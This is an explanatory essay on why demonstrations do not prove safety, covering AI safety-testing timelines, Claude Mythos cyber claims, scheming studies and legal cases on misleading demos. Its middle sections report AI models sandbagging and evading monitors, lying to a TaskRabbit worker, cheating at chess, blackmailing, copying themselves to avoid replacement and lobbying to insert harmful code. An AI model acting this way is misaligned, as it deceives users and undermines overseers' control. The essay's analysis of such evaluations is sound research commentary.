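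He is more convincing about why the Florida run didn't help. Investors expect founders to exaggerate, so they had little reason to believe him when he said the chance of a fatal accident had been about one in a million. The run could not confirm his estimate, because a truck with a one in 100 chance of a fatal crash would also have finished safely 99% of the time. The evidence that could distinguish between these two levels of risk was in Starsky's test records, which an investor would have needed time and some expertise to judge.

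## How do demonstrations affect safety testing and decisions to release AI models?

Starsky's run in Florida could not show that its truck was safe, although a crash would have shown that it wasn't. Similarly, if an AI model breaks into a computer network once in front of competent witnesses, that proves it has this dangerous ability. But calling a model safe means claiming that it will behave safely and reliably whatever its users ask of it, and no collection of good examples can establish that.

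Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 500 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no failures. If people make 100,000 such attempts after the release, about 100 will succeed. Real attackers will probably succeed more often, because they look for requests that work and then reuse them.

Picking the best of ten attempts is reasonable when testing whether a model is dangerous. A 30% success rate makes a laundry robot a poor product, but it makes a model used for attacks a serious threat. An attacker who can try ten times will almost certainly succeed at least once, unless an early failure alerts the victim.

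A test in which the model fails to do something dangerous is harder to interpret. The testers may have given it too little computing time or the wrong tools, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra could sandbag without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. It also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

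### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its preparedness framework, a set of rules for checking whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. In July, the Washington Post reported, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that testers had squeezed these checks into a single week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's three anonymous sources.

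OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that one week was enough to finish the tests but "not the best way to do it". The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities. In April it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

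That plan is the best evidence that the tests could have changed the launch, because OpenAI could have acted on a bad result and still kept its date. The plan would have helped less with an ambiguous result. An unexpectedly high score on a test of biological knowledge might be a fluke, a scoring error or a real ability, and it can take days to find out which. The team had warned OpenAI's safety advisers that there would be little time to analyse the results.

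Outside red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had longer with earlier versions. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen quotes OpenAI's statement that they had access to successive versions from early March, about two and a half months before the launch.

The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they objected that OpenAI was treating its new safety process as an afterthought. A test starts to resemble a demonstration when everyone has already assumed the result. Uber's engineers were also working under a deadline when they turned off hard braking while the company was preparing demonstrations, though nobody has shown that the deadline drove their decision.

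### How long do testers get now?

OpenAI said in 2024 that it would allow more time in future. miclchen collected the published figures for outside testers, and they show no steady trend. METR and SecureBio are independent research groups, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
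| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

All of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days recommended for most such evaluations in the European Union's code of practice. The list is incomplete because many companies don't publish testing times, and miclchen compiled it with an AI model and checked only some entries. Testers also do different work, so three days may be enough for one and far too few for another. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because designing the experiments would have taken too long, which was more useful to readers than a rushed report of no problems.

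*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reported that some testers were getting days when they used to get weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the fact that the arrangement is voluntary, since testers who depend on a company for access "have to stay on their good side".

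Two months later, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that AISI had received no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Only selected American organisations could use that model, but AISI had been able to test its predecessor under a similar restriction.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a more encouraging case. In July 2026, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test, and OpenAI paused new training for two weeks. In August, after testing Astra internally, OpenAI said it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company promised more testing and slower development until suitable safeguards were ready. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that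 the release was delayed by "a certain number of weeks", partly because OpenAI took extra time to make sure Astra was safe. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

In this case, OpenAI delayed Astra's launch because of an accident and a worrying test result. The delay was probably easier because outsiders didn't know the planned release date, so OpenAI had no public promise to break.

The Hugging Face break-in also shows that testing just before a launch can be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad goals would already do harm during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators want outsiders to start testing while the company is still training the model.

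### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview by showing how much damage it could do. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access and up to $100 million in usage credits to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws first.

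The announcement described three examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in the core of Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

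These three examples are good evidence that such flaws exist, because the software's maintainers had already patched them. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that Anthropic knew them in April. But three chosen examples don't show how many searches found nothing, or whether an older model would have found the same flaws.

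Anthropic researchers acknowledged the limits of this approach in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that such evaluations were "helpful for showcasing a model's capabilities" but that the researchers would ideally have had good benchmarks. No public benchmark was hard enough when Mythos Preview came out, but two harder ones appeared within weeks. The task in ExploitBench is to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, the ability to run any code, on 21 of them, and no other model using the same software reached it on any. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 flaws as intended, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, and ExploitBench's creators verified the results on that benchmark.

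In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a weakness in code from working out how to exploit it in an attack, two abilities that the announcement had presented together. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

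The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE said that some small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw may be easier than discovering it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems better than the earlier tools.

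Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear and that much of the benefit probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Two of Anthropic's three examples were about finding old flaws, where the evidence for a large improvement is weaker.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos could be read as a warning or as an advertisement. Simon Willison's launch-day post, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), supported the restriction. If other companies were soon going to have similar models, defenders needed a head start, and they couldn't organise one without knowing about the danger. Anthropic also gave up general sales of its best model, at least for a time.

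However, the page that warned of the danger also listed the model's prices, quoted praise from partners and advertised record coding scores. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value. By May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) was reporting that the alarm had gone too far, although a user quoted in it said that the model found more than its predecessors with simpler instructions. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin, whose explainer video had helped spread the alarm, put his answer at "50/50".

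Both readings seem partly right. The jump in exploitation was real and justified some restriction, but the claims about finding flaws were stronger than the evidence for them. A restricted release also makes exaggeration harder to catch, because the people who might object can't try the model. AISI, which could try it, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. It also warned that the network had no active defenders and that there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

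### Chimpanzees and scheming

Researchers who study the dangers of AI can also choose striking examples. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025), compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. In a well-known example, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and funding for the field collapsed after he published.

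In a story from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model pretended to be blind to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeated the story often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. The full exchange is not public, so readers can't tell how much the researcher hinted that the model should lie.

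Summerfield and colleagues also found weak controls. In one study, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly and took its compliance as a warning about sandbagging. The result is equally consistent with a model following instructions. In other experiments, researchers instruct a model both to finish its task at all costs and to shut down, and report that it sometimes keeps going. Summerfield and colleagues propose a harmless comparison in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another is better. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown result may reflect conflicting instructions rather than a drive to survive.

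They accepted some of the findings and did not argue that scheming is impossible. They agreed, for example, that OpenAI's o3 was cheating when it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program. But they objected that the same study also counted merely unexpected moves as possible hacks.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies agreed with much of this but replied that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. He argued that controls are essential for estimating how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, but that a single clear case can be enough to show that a model is capable of something sophisticated. Red-teamers try to refute universal claims, such as "this model always follows its developer's rules", and one counterexample does that, however contrived the scenario. He used this argument to defend a study in which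 a model blackmailed a fictional employee, and said the study had been presented as a stress test from the start.

The two sides also disagree about words such as "pretending". Summerfield and colleagues think such words are misleading when applied to a system that can play many roles. Defenders answer that it is hard even to define deception without mentioning what one party believes and what it wants another to believe.

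The defence of red-teaming is sound, and follows from the asymmetry between danger and safety. But people tend to leave out the test conditions when they retell the results. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton telling an audience in London that a chatbot had "actually copied itself onto the other server" after learning that researchers planned to replace it. To judge how worrying this is, a listener would need to know what instructions the chatbot had received and how often it did this.

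One newer account is as striking as the TaskRabbit story, but it also includes how often such behaviour occurred and under what conditions. Ticong reports that AISI's tests in 2026 recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 of the actions involving Claude Mythos 5. One agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project by inventing identities and using them to lobby a maintainer. AISI said that it had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the company's safeguards, so the 8% of runs affected does not estimate how often this would happen to ordinary customers.

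### Was the tested version the released one?

AISI's April evaluation of Mythos Preview had a different gap, because it tested an earlier checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed the corporate network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

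According to The Decoder, Anthropic's partners received the newer checkpoint. Epoch AI says they got it on 7 April, the day of the announcement. So AISI's first report understated the capabilities of the model that partners were already using. The report also didn't mention that the versions differed, which AISI may not have known.

The difference between three and six successes could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result and the benchmarks Epoch AI collected make luck less likely. The mix-up also affected the public argument. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in three of ten attempts too, and Epoch AI thinks some people considered the two models equal because they were looking at scores from the early version of Mythos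 Preview.

Companies have a good reason to share early versions, because testers get more time with them. If an early version is far below a dangerous threshold, small later improvements won't matter much. OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it gave testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

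But readers can allow for later improvements only if the report states which version the testers had. Otherwise they are in much the same position as Figure AI's investors, who allegedly saw a safety plan that the company then gutted. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic said that one check covered two partly trained versions, the final version, and a "helpful-only" version.

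A product can also differ from the tested model without any further training. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* criticized OpenAI for selling a "Pro" version of its best model without a separate safety report. It later added that OpenAI had done this since at least o3-pro, and that Pro versions were probably the ordinary model with more computing power and extra software. It still kept its recommendations, because the whole system can do more than the model alone. AISI's April tests support this concern, since Mythos Preview kept getting further into the simulated network as AISI let it do more computing, up to the limit of the test.

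## When is a misleading demonstration against the law?

In a 1965 case about shaving cream, the US Supreme Court decided that a company can break the law with a staged demonstration even if its product can do everything the audience saw.

### Shaving sandpaper

Colgate-Palmolive ran three one-minute television commercials to show how well its Rapid Shave cream softened whatever it touched. An announcer promised proof, the cream went onto what looked like tough, dry sandpaper, and a razor immediately shaved it clean. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass with sand on it, according to Warren's opinion for the Court in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (1965). Rapid Shave could shave real sandpaper, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking.

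The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, objected to both the missing 80 minutes and the plexiglass. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, only the plexiglass was in dispute. Real sandpaper would have looked like plain coloured paper on television, and Colgate argued that buyers cared only whether the cream worked.

The justices assumed for the sake of argument that the product worked exactly as shown. Colgate had still falsely told viewers in its commercials that they were seeing the experiment for themselves. The Court held that this was deceptive in its own right, because a seller may not use a falsehood to overcome a buyer's wish for proof, even if the buyer ends up happy with the product. It compared the plexiglass to an invented testimonial from a respected source, which is illegal however good the product is. If Colgate couldn't show the experiment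 honestly on television, it would have to advertise some other way.

The ruling allows props that aren't offered as proof. An advertisement can show actors happily eating mashed potato that looks like ice cream, but it would become deceptive if it invited viewers to judge the ice cream's rich texture for themselves.

By this reasoning, a company that films a remotely operated robot and presents the film as proof of autonomy is deceiving its customers, even if the robot could have done the job alone. The ruling is much less useful against a company that publishes only its best take. If the laundry company films ten takes and publishes the best, viewers are still right to believe they are watching a real robot fold a real shirt. The FTC would have to show that the advertisement also implied that the robot was reliable, perhaps through a slogan such as "never fold a shirt again".

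### What counts as securities fraud?

The main American law against companies misleading investors is Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, together with Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under it. A violation requires a false or misleading statement that is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important. Whoever made the statement must also have known that it was misleading or been reckless about whether it was.

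A demonstration can count as a statement. The SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani* (2018) lists "product demonstrations" among the ways Theranos misled its investors. Theranos was a private company, so the law clearly applies even to companies that aren't listed on a stock market.

Investors who sue for their own losses must also show that they relied on the statement and that it caused the loss. The SEC doesn't have to show either. For some charges under the Securities Act of 1933, it needs to prove only carelessness. Prosecutors have to prove a deliberate crime beyond reasonable doubt.

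Because fraud requires intent, investors can be misled without anyone committing fraud if the person speaking to them has also been fooled. Suppose the laundry company's engineers rig a demonstration for their chief executive, who then sincerely tells investors that the robot is almost ready. The statement is false, but making it is not fraud unless the chief executive recklessly ignored warnings. To convict the engineers, prosecutors would probably have to show that they meant to deceive investors and not just their boss.

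### Praise, forecasts and claims about today

Courts call vague praise "puffery" and assume that no reasonable person relies on it. Forecasts get some protection too, because an honest prediction can turn out wrong. The laundry company could say any of the following about its robot.

| Statement | Kind of claim | How the law usually treats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It will transform your home" | Praise | Too vague to be false |
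| "We expect it to work without an operator next year" | Forecast | Usually safe if the company believes it and explains the risks |
| "It works without an operator" | Present ability | Fraud if the company knows that an operator is helping and investors would care |
| "It folded 95% of shirts in our tests" | Measured result | The same, and easy to check against the company's records |

A forecast can still be fraudulent if the person making it doesn't believe it. But disbelief is hard to prove, so a careful company has a reason to present its boldest claims as forecasts.

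An order from a U.S. District Court (2025) in California separates two Tesla claims that drivers sued over. The first, from October 2016, was that every car leaving the factory already had the hardware for full self-driving. The second was a prediction that a Tesla would be able to drive itself across the country within the following year. An engineer could have checked the hardware claim when Tesla made it, but nobody could show that the prediction was wrong until the year was over, and even then it might have been an honest mistake.

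Suing over a claim about present ability is still difficult. In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin let two groups of California drivers sue Tesla together. She thought thousands of people had probably seen the hardware claim on Tesla's website, and she pointed to the company's inability to "demonstrate a long-distance autonomous drive with any of its vehicles" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals later broke up the group case because there was no proof that all the drivers had seen the same statement. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. Few people will pay for their own lawsuit over the price of a software package, even though the ruling didn't find that Tesla's claim was true.

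On 2 December 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by Tesla investors over the capabilities and safety record of the company's self-driving technology. It found that the investors had not identified any false statement they could sue over (Perera, 2025, *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*).

### California's ruling on "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, had more success. In November 2023 it accused Tesla of misleading advertising. The case covered the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and text on Tesla's website from May 2021 onwards, so it left open whether the 2016 film was lawful. The text described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do that then, and the DMV said in December 2025 that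 they still couldn't.

Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes involving state agencies, was not persuaded. The judge wrote that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026), and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days.

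California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced on 16 December that the department agreed Tesla had broken the law but would reduce the penalty. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the other name at issue to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the 2023 accusation. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reported on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so kept both licences.

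In a complaint dated 13 February, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the DMV's order, which it called "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*).

The DMV got Tesla to change its wording, which the private lawsuits had not done. But this took 27 months from the first accusation, and Tesla did not lose a day of sales.

### Federal cases over AI claims

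Lawyers call exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing". No federal law specifically covers it, and agencies have used the ordinary rules on fraud and deceptive advertising against it. Most of the cases below come from *The First Real Test*, a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The details on Presto come from State of AI, a website that tracks enforcement.

| Company and agency | What it claimed | What officials said | Outcome |
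| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphia and Global Predictions (SEC) | AI guided their investment services | They didn't have the abilities they advertised | Penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 in 2024 |
| Kubient (SEC and Justice Department) | Its AI caught about 300% more advertising fraud than rivals did | The company had no actual data behind this | The former chief executive pleaded guilty and got a year and a day in prison |
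| Presto Automation (SEC) | Its AI took restaurant orders | Another company owned the AI, and people stepped in far more often than investors had heard | Settled in January 2025 with no fine |
| Nate (SEC and Justice Department) | Its AI completed purchases | It automated effectively none of them | The founder has pleaded not guilty |
| Workado (FTC) | Its software detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | It was about 53% accurate on general text | Agreed in 2025 to stop making claims it couldn't support |

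Companies that settle usually neither admit nor deny the allegations, so courts have had little chance to decide where exaggeration becomes fraud. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, may be the first person to take a case like this to trial. The court scheduled a conference in his criminal case for 5 November 2026.

Prosecutors also allege that Saniger had staff prioritise investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly for them. If so, an investor who quietly bought something to test the app was unknowingly watching a demonstration.

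Workado's mistake was more ordinary. The FTC said the company built its detector for academic writing, then advertised it for text of every kind. The 98 per cent score may have been fair for academic writing alone.

Federal enforcement has weakened in some ways, though the agencies haven't abandoned these cases. According to Quinn Emanuel, the SEC is bringing fewer cases overall but set up a unit in February 2025 whose duties include AI fraud. The SEC's enforcement director said in May 2026 that the agency was going "back to basics", including fraud in what companies disclose. In April 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged executives of a company that claimed to sell AI-driven business automation, though the charges concern what the executives said about the company's finances. President Trump's pardon of Nikola's founder in 2025 presumably made other founders less afraid of prosecution.

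*AI-Washing Liability* (Sneider, 2026) reports that the FTC had brought at least twelve cases over deceptive AI marketing since 2024. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, citing the administration's plan to remove obstacles to AI. That case was about customers being able to write fake reviews with the tool, not exaggerated claims about its abilities, so the cancellation is weak evidence that the FTC will tolerate false demonstrations.

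Private investors filed seven class actions over companies' AI claims in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to a count that Quinn Emanuel cites.

### The investors' case over Siri

One of the largest such suits is against Apple. South Korea's National Pension Service, which manages over $900 billion, leads a proposed class of people who bought Apple shares between May 2024 and May 2025. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* notes that Apple's settlement with iPhone buyers does not resolve this case. Half of the suit concerns a separate dispute over the App Store.

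The National Pension Service's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) alleges that the technology in the June 2024 Siri demonstration "simply did not exist". It names Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, and other executives as defendants. Apple's later claim that the features were "Available now" is probably easier to challenge than the demonstration, because "coming this fall" is a forecast and Federighi says Apple filmed working software.

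Apple asked the judge to dismiss the suit in February 2026. It argued there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that two of the Siri features would take longer than expected, according to a Reuters report quoted by 9to5Mac. This argument is a serious problem for the investors. Their complaint says the new Siri got nearly a third of requests wrong in internal testing, but that closely matches what Siri's chief told staff in March 2025, nine months after the demonstration, so it may not show what Apple knew in June 2024. Federighi's reported shock when he tried the software on his own phone also suggests he hadn't known how bad it was. The investors could reply that an executive who advertises features for months without trying them is reckless.

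The shareholders suing Apple will also have trouble measuring their losses. Apple's shares fell 4.8% around the announcement of the delay in March 2025, which fits their account fairly well. But in their complaint they also blame a critical Wall Street Journal article for a 9.2% fall on 3 April. President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs the evening before, and the whole American market fell sharply that day.

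*Apple, Inc*, a page kept by the investors' lawyers at Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, listed the written arguments on Apple's motion as complete in August 2026 and listed no ruling. If the judge lets the case continue, the investors can demand Apple's internal records, which might show how much of the demonstration was real.

### What the law leaves out

Laws against misleading demonstrations protect customers and investors, so they mostly don't cover demonstrations inside a company. A team that rehearses one driving route for months to impress its chief executive may be wasting the company's money, but the executive can deal with that by firing someone. These laws can apply if the false impression reaches investors or customers, though intent can then be hard to prove.

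Staging a demonstration is also generally legal if the company discloses it. The FTC's order against Colgate covered only an "undisclosed" mock-up, and the laundry company can sell its robot with a film captioned "operated by a person". Viewers have to be able to notice and understand the disclosure, so a correction hidden behind a link may not be enough.

Selective reporting of true benchmark results is harder to classify. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements, but a half-truth can. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake is silent if he doesn't mention it to his parents, but tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

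Suppose an AI company runs ten reasoning benchmarks, beats its rivals on four and publishes only those four scores. If it adds no claim, leaving out the other six is close to a pure omission. If it writes "the best model for reasoning" above the chart, investors have a better argument that omitting the other six made the headline misleading, though the company would call the headline puffery. A chart that combines scores from two variants under one model's name is riskier, because it shows an ability that no single model has.

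### Selling shares to the public

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States has to file a registration statement with the SEC, describing its business, finances and risks. When a private company raises money, it may lawfully stay silent about some facts that a registration statement has to include, such as major risks and known trends that could affect future results. If an AI company's main product fails a third of the time and customers are leaving because of it, the company may have to say so in its registration statement.

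The rules on intent are also stricter. If the registration statement contains an important falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue the company without showing that anyone meant to deceive them. The laundry company in the earlier example could be liable if its registration statement included the chief executive's claim, even though the chief executive was sincerely repeating what the engineers had shown. The legal protection for forecasts in private suits also doesn't cover a company's first public offering.

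The documents for Kubient's public offering included its claim about catching 300% more fraud, so these rules don't stop a determined liar. They probably do more to prevent careless exaggeration. Company directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable, and their main defence is that they investigated properly. That gives them a reason to ask for the record of all ten takes, which many private investors never do.

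A launch video is not normally part of the registration statement, so the strictest rules don't apply to it. During an offering, a company must avoid publicity that seems intended to raise interest in its shares, but it can usually keep advertising its products as before. Once its shares are trading, a demonstration for customers may also move the share price, and investors can sue over it, as Apple's investors have. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's regular reports, and the company must have procedures for getting important information to these two officers, including bad news that staff would rather keep out of a demonstration.

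## What makes a demonstration useful and trustworthy?

Some heavily staged demonstrations have helped the products they were meant to sell. A well-known example is the presentation of the first iPhone on 9 January 2007. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, got through the 90-minute show without a visible fault, and Apple began selling the phone on 29 June.

### The golden path

The phone on stage was far from finished. According to Macmillan's *The Moon Mission*, the first chapter of a book by the journalist Fred Vogelstein, it could play part of a song or video but crashed before the end. It worked if someone sent an email and then browsed the web, but not in the opposite order. By trial and error, engineers found what they called "the golden path", a set of tasks in a fixed order that made the phone look as if it worked.

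They also soldered antenna wires to the phones, and AT&T, the phone's carrier, brought in a portable cell tower. They expected the radio to crash and restart at some point, so they programmed the screen to show five bars of signal whatever the real strength. Jobs kept several phones on stage so he could switch when one ran low on memory.

Spare phones can make a demonstration much more likely to succeed. If each of a dozen segments worked 90% of the time, Jobs would have had a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of getting through all of them. If he could switch unnoticed to a second phone whenever the first failed, each segment would go wrong only 1% of the time, and his chance would rise to 89%. Jobs rehearsed for five days, and Andy Grignon, the senior engineer for the phone's radios, rarely saw him finish without a glitch.

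### What the deadline did for the engineering

Apple's secrecy had kept the people building the iPhone apart. Hardware engineers tested the electronics with substitute code, while software engineers used simulators. Samsung made the processor and Infineon made the cell radio, but Apple had not let the two companies work together. The two chips did not communicate reliably, and the problem took up much of the four months before the presentation. Apple finally flew engineers from both companies to its headquarters to help.

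A presentation in which one phone has to do everything makes faults between components hard to ignore. Ten components form 45 pairs, and a team that tests only its own component may never see these faults. For his finale, Jobs planned to play music, take a call, put it on hold for a second call, email a photo to the second caller, look something up for the first, and return to the music. All of that had to work on the same phone. The Siri team's features, by contrast, could look good one at a time and then fail when engineers merged the code.

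It is less clear how much the January date helped, since Apple also had a contract with AT&T and had to start selling the phone in June. Apple might have avoided some of the trouble by letting Samsung and Infineon talk earlier. Engineers also spent weeks on work that didn't improve the product, attaching circuit boards to the stage phones so that a big screen could show the display without Jobs's finger in the way.

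### Why it turned out well

Jobs knew how bad the phone was because his team had shown him a prototype in Apple's boardroom in autumn 2006. It dropped calls, stopped charging early and corrupted data, according to Vogelstein's reporting, quoted by Cult of Mac. "We don't have a product yet," Jobs told them, a line that Elmer-DeWitt (2008) highlighted in *A must read*. The demonstration failed in front of the chief executive and was probably more useful to Apple than a smooth one. Jobs also had some of his top engineers use prototypes as their only phones to find bugs.

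Apple then had 24 weeks to fix problems the audience had not seen. Vogelstein reports that touching the letter "e" often made other letters pop up, and typed letters appeared after a delay. Apple had to redesign the screen assembly for glass and invent a way to test antennas in large numbers. In April, Fortune's *Don't expect to take an iPhone home in June* (2007) warned that the software was clearly unfinished and that many buyers might have to wait until the weather turned cold.

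An early, flattering demonstration does much less harm if nobody has to rely on the product until it works. Nobody could buy an iPhone in the months between its demonstration and its release, so if Apple had failed, the loss would have fallen mostly on Apple and AT&T. In 2024, however, Apple used unfinished Siri features to sell phones that reached shops long before the features did. Theranos was testing patients' blood, so patients were relying on its technology before it worked.

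The iPhone team did share one habit with Tesla's. When Jobs or the head of iPhone software had a dropped call, engineers drove around his house looking for the cause, so often that they worried the neighbours would call the police. They also drove test loops elsewhere, using phones that dialled automatically and computers that recorded the results.

All of this is easier to say with hindsight. The audience at the iPhone demonstration could not have told the fixed signal bars from real ones, and if Apple had never finished the phone, people would now mention those bars alongside the truck Nikola filmed rolling down a hill. We also hear about the iPhone because it succeeded. The case is good evidence that a company can stage a demonstration heavily and still deliver the product, but it gives no reason to trust the next heavily staged demonstration.

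### The desert races

Audiences get better evidence when they set the task. In 2004, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle won a desert race from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. None of the 15 finalists finished the race on 13 March, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, and the best covered less than eight miles.

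DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, said it "didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course", because the agency wanted to get people interested in the problem (Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004)). A start-up whose product had failed like that in public would have struggled to raise money. DARPA announced a second race the next day.

This time 195 teams entered, and five vehicles completed the 132-mile course in October 2005, according to DARPA (2014). Stanford University's car, Stanley, won $2 million with a time of 6 hours 53 minutes, an average of about 19 mph. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reports that 23 vehicles competed on the day and that they had to finish within ten hours to qualify for the prize. Four of the five finishers took less than seven and a half hours.

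DARPA chose the course and gave the teams the exact route only two hours before the race started, so they could not rehearse it. Each team had to race in public on the scheduled day and could not leave a failure out of the results. DARPA did not need any particular team to win. It told Congress that the format allowed "direct evaluation and comparison" of many competing technologies (*Report to Congress*, 2006).

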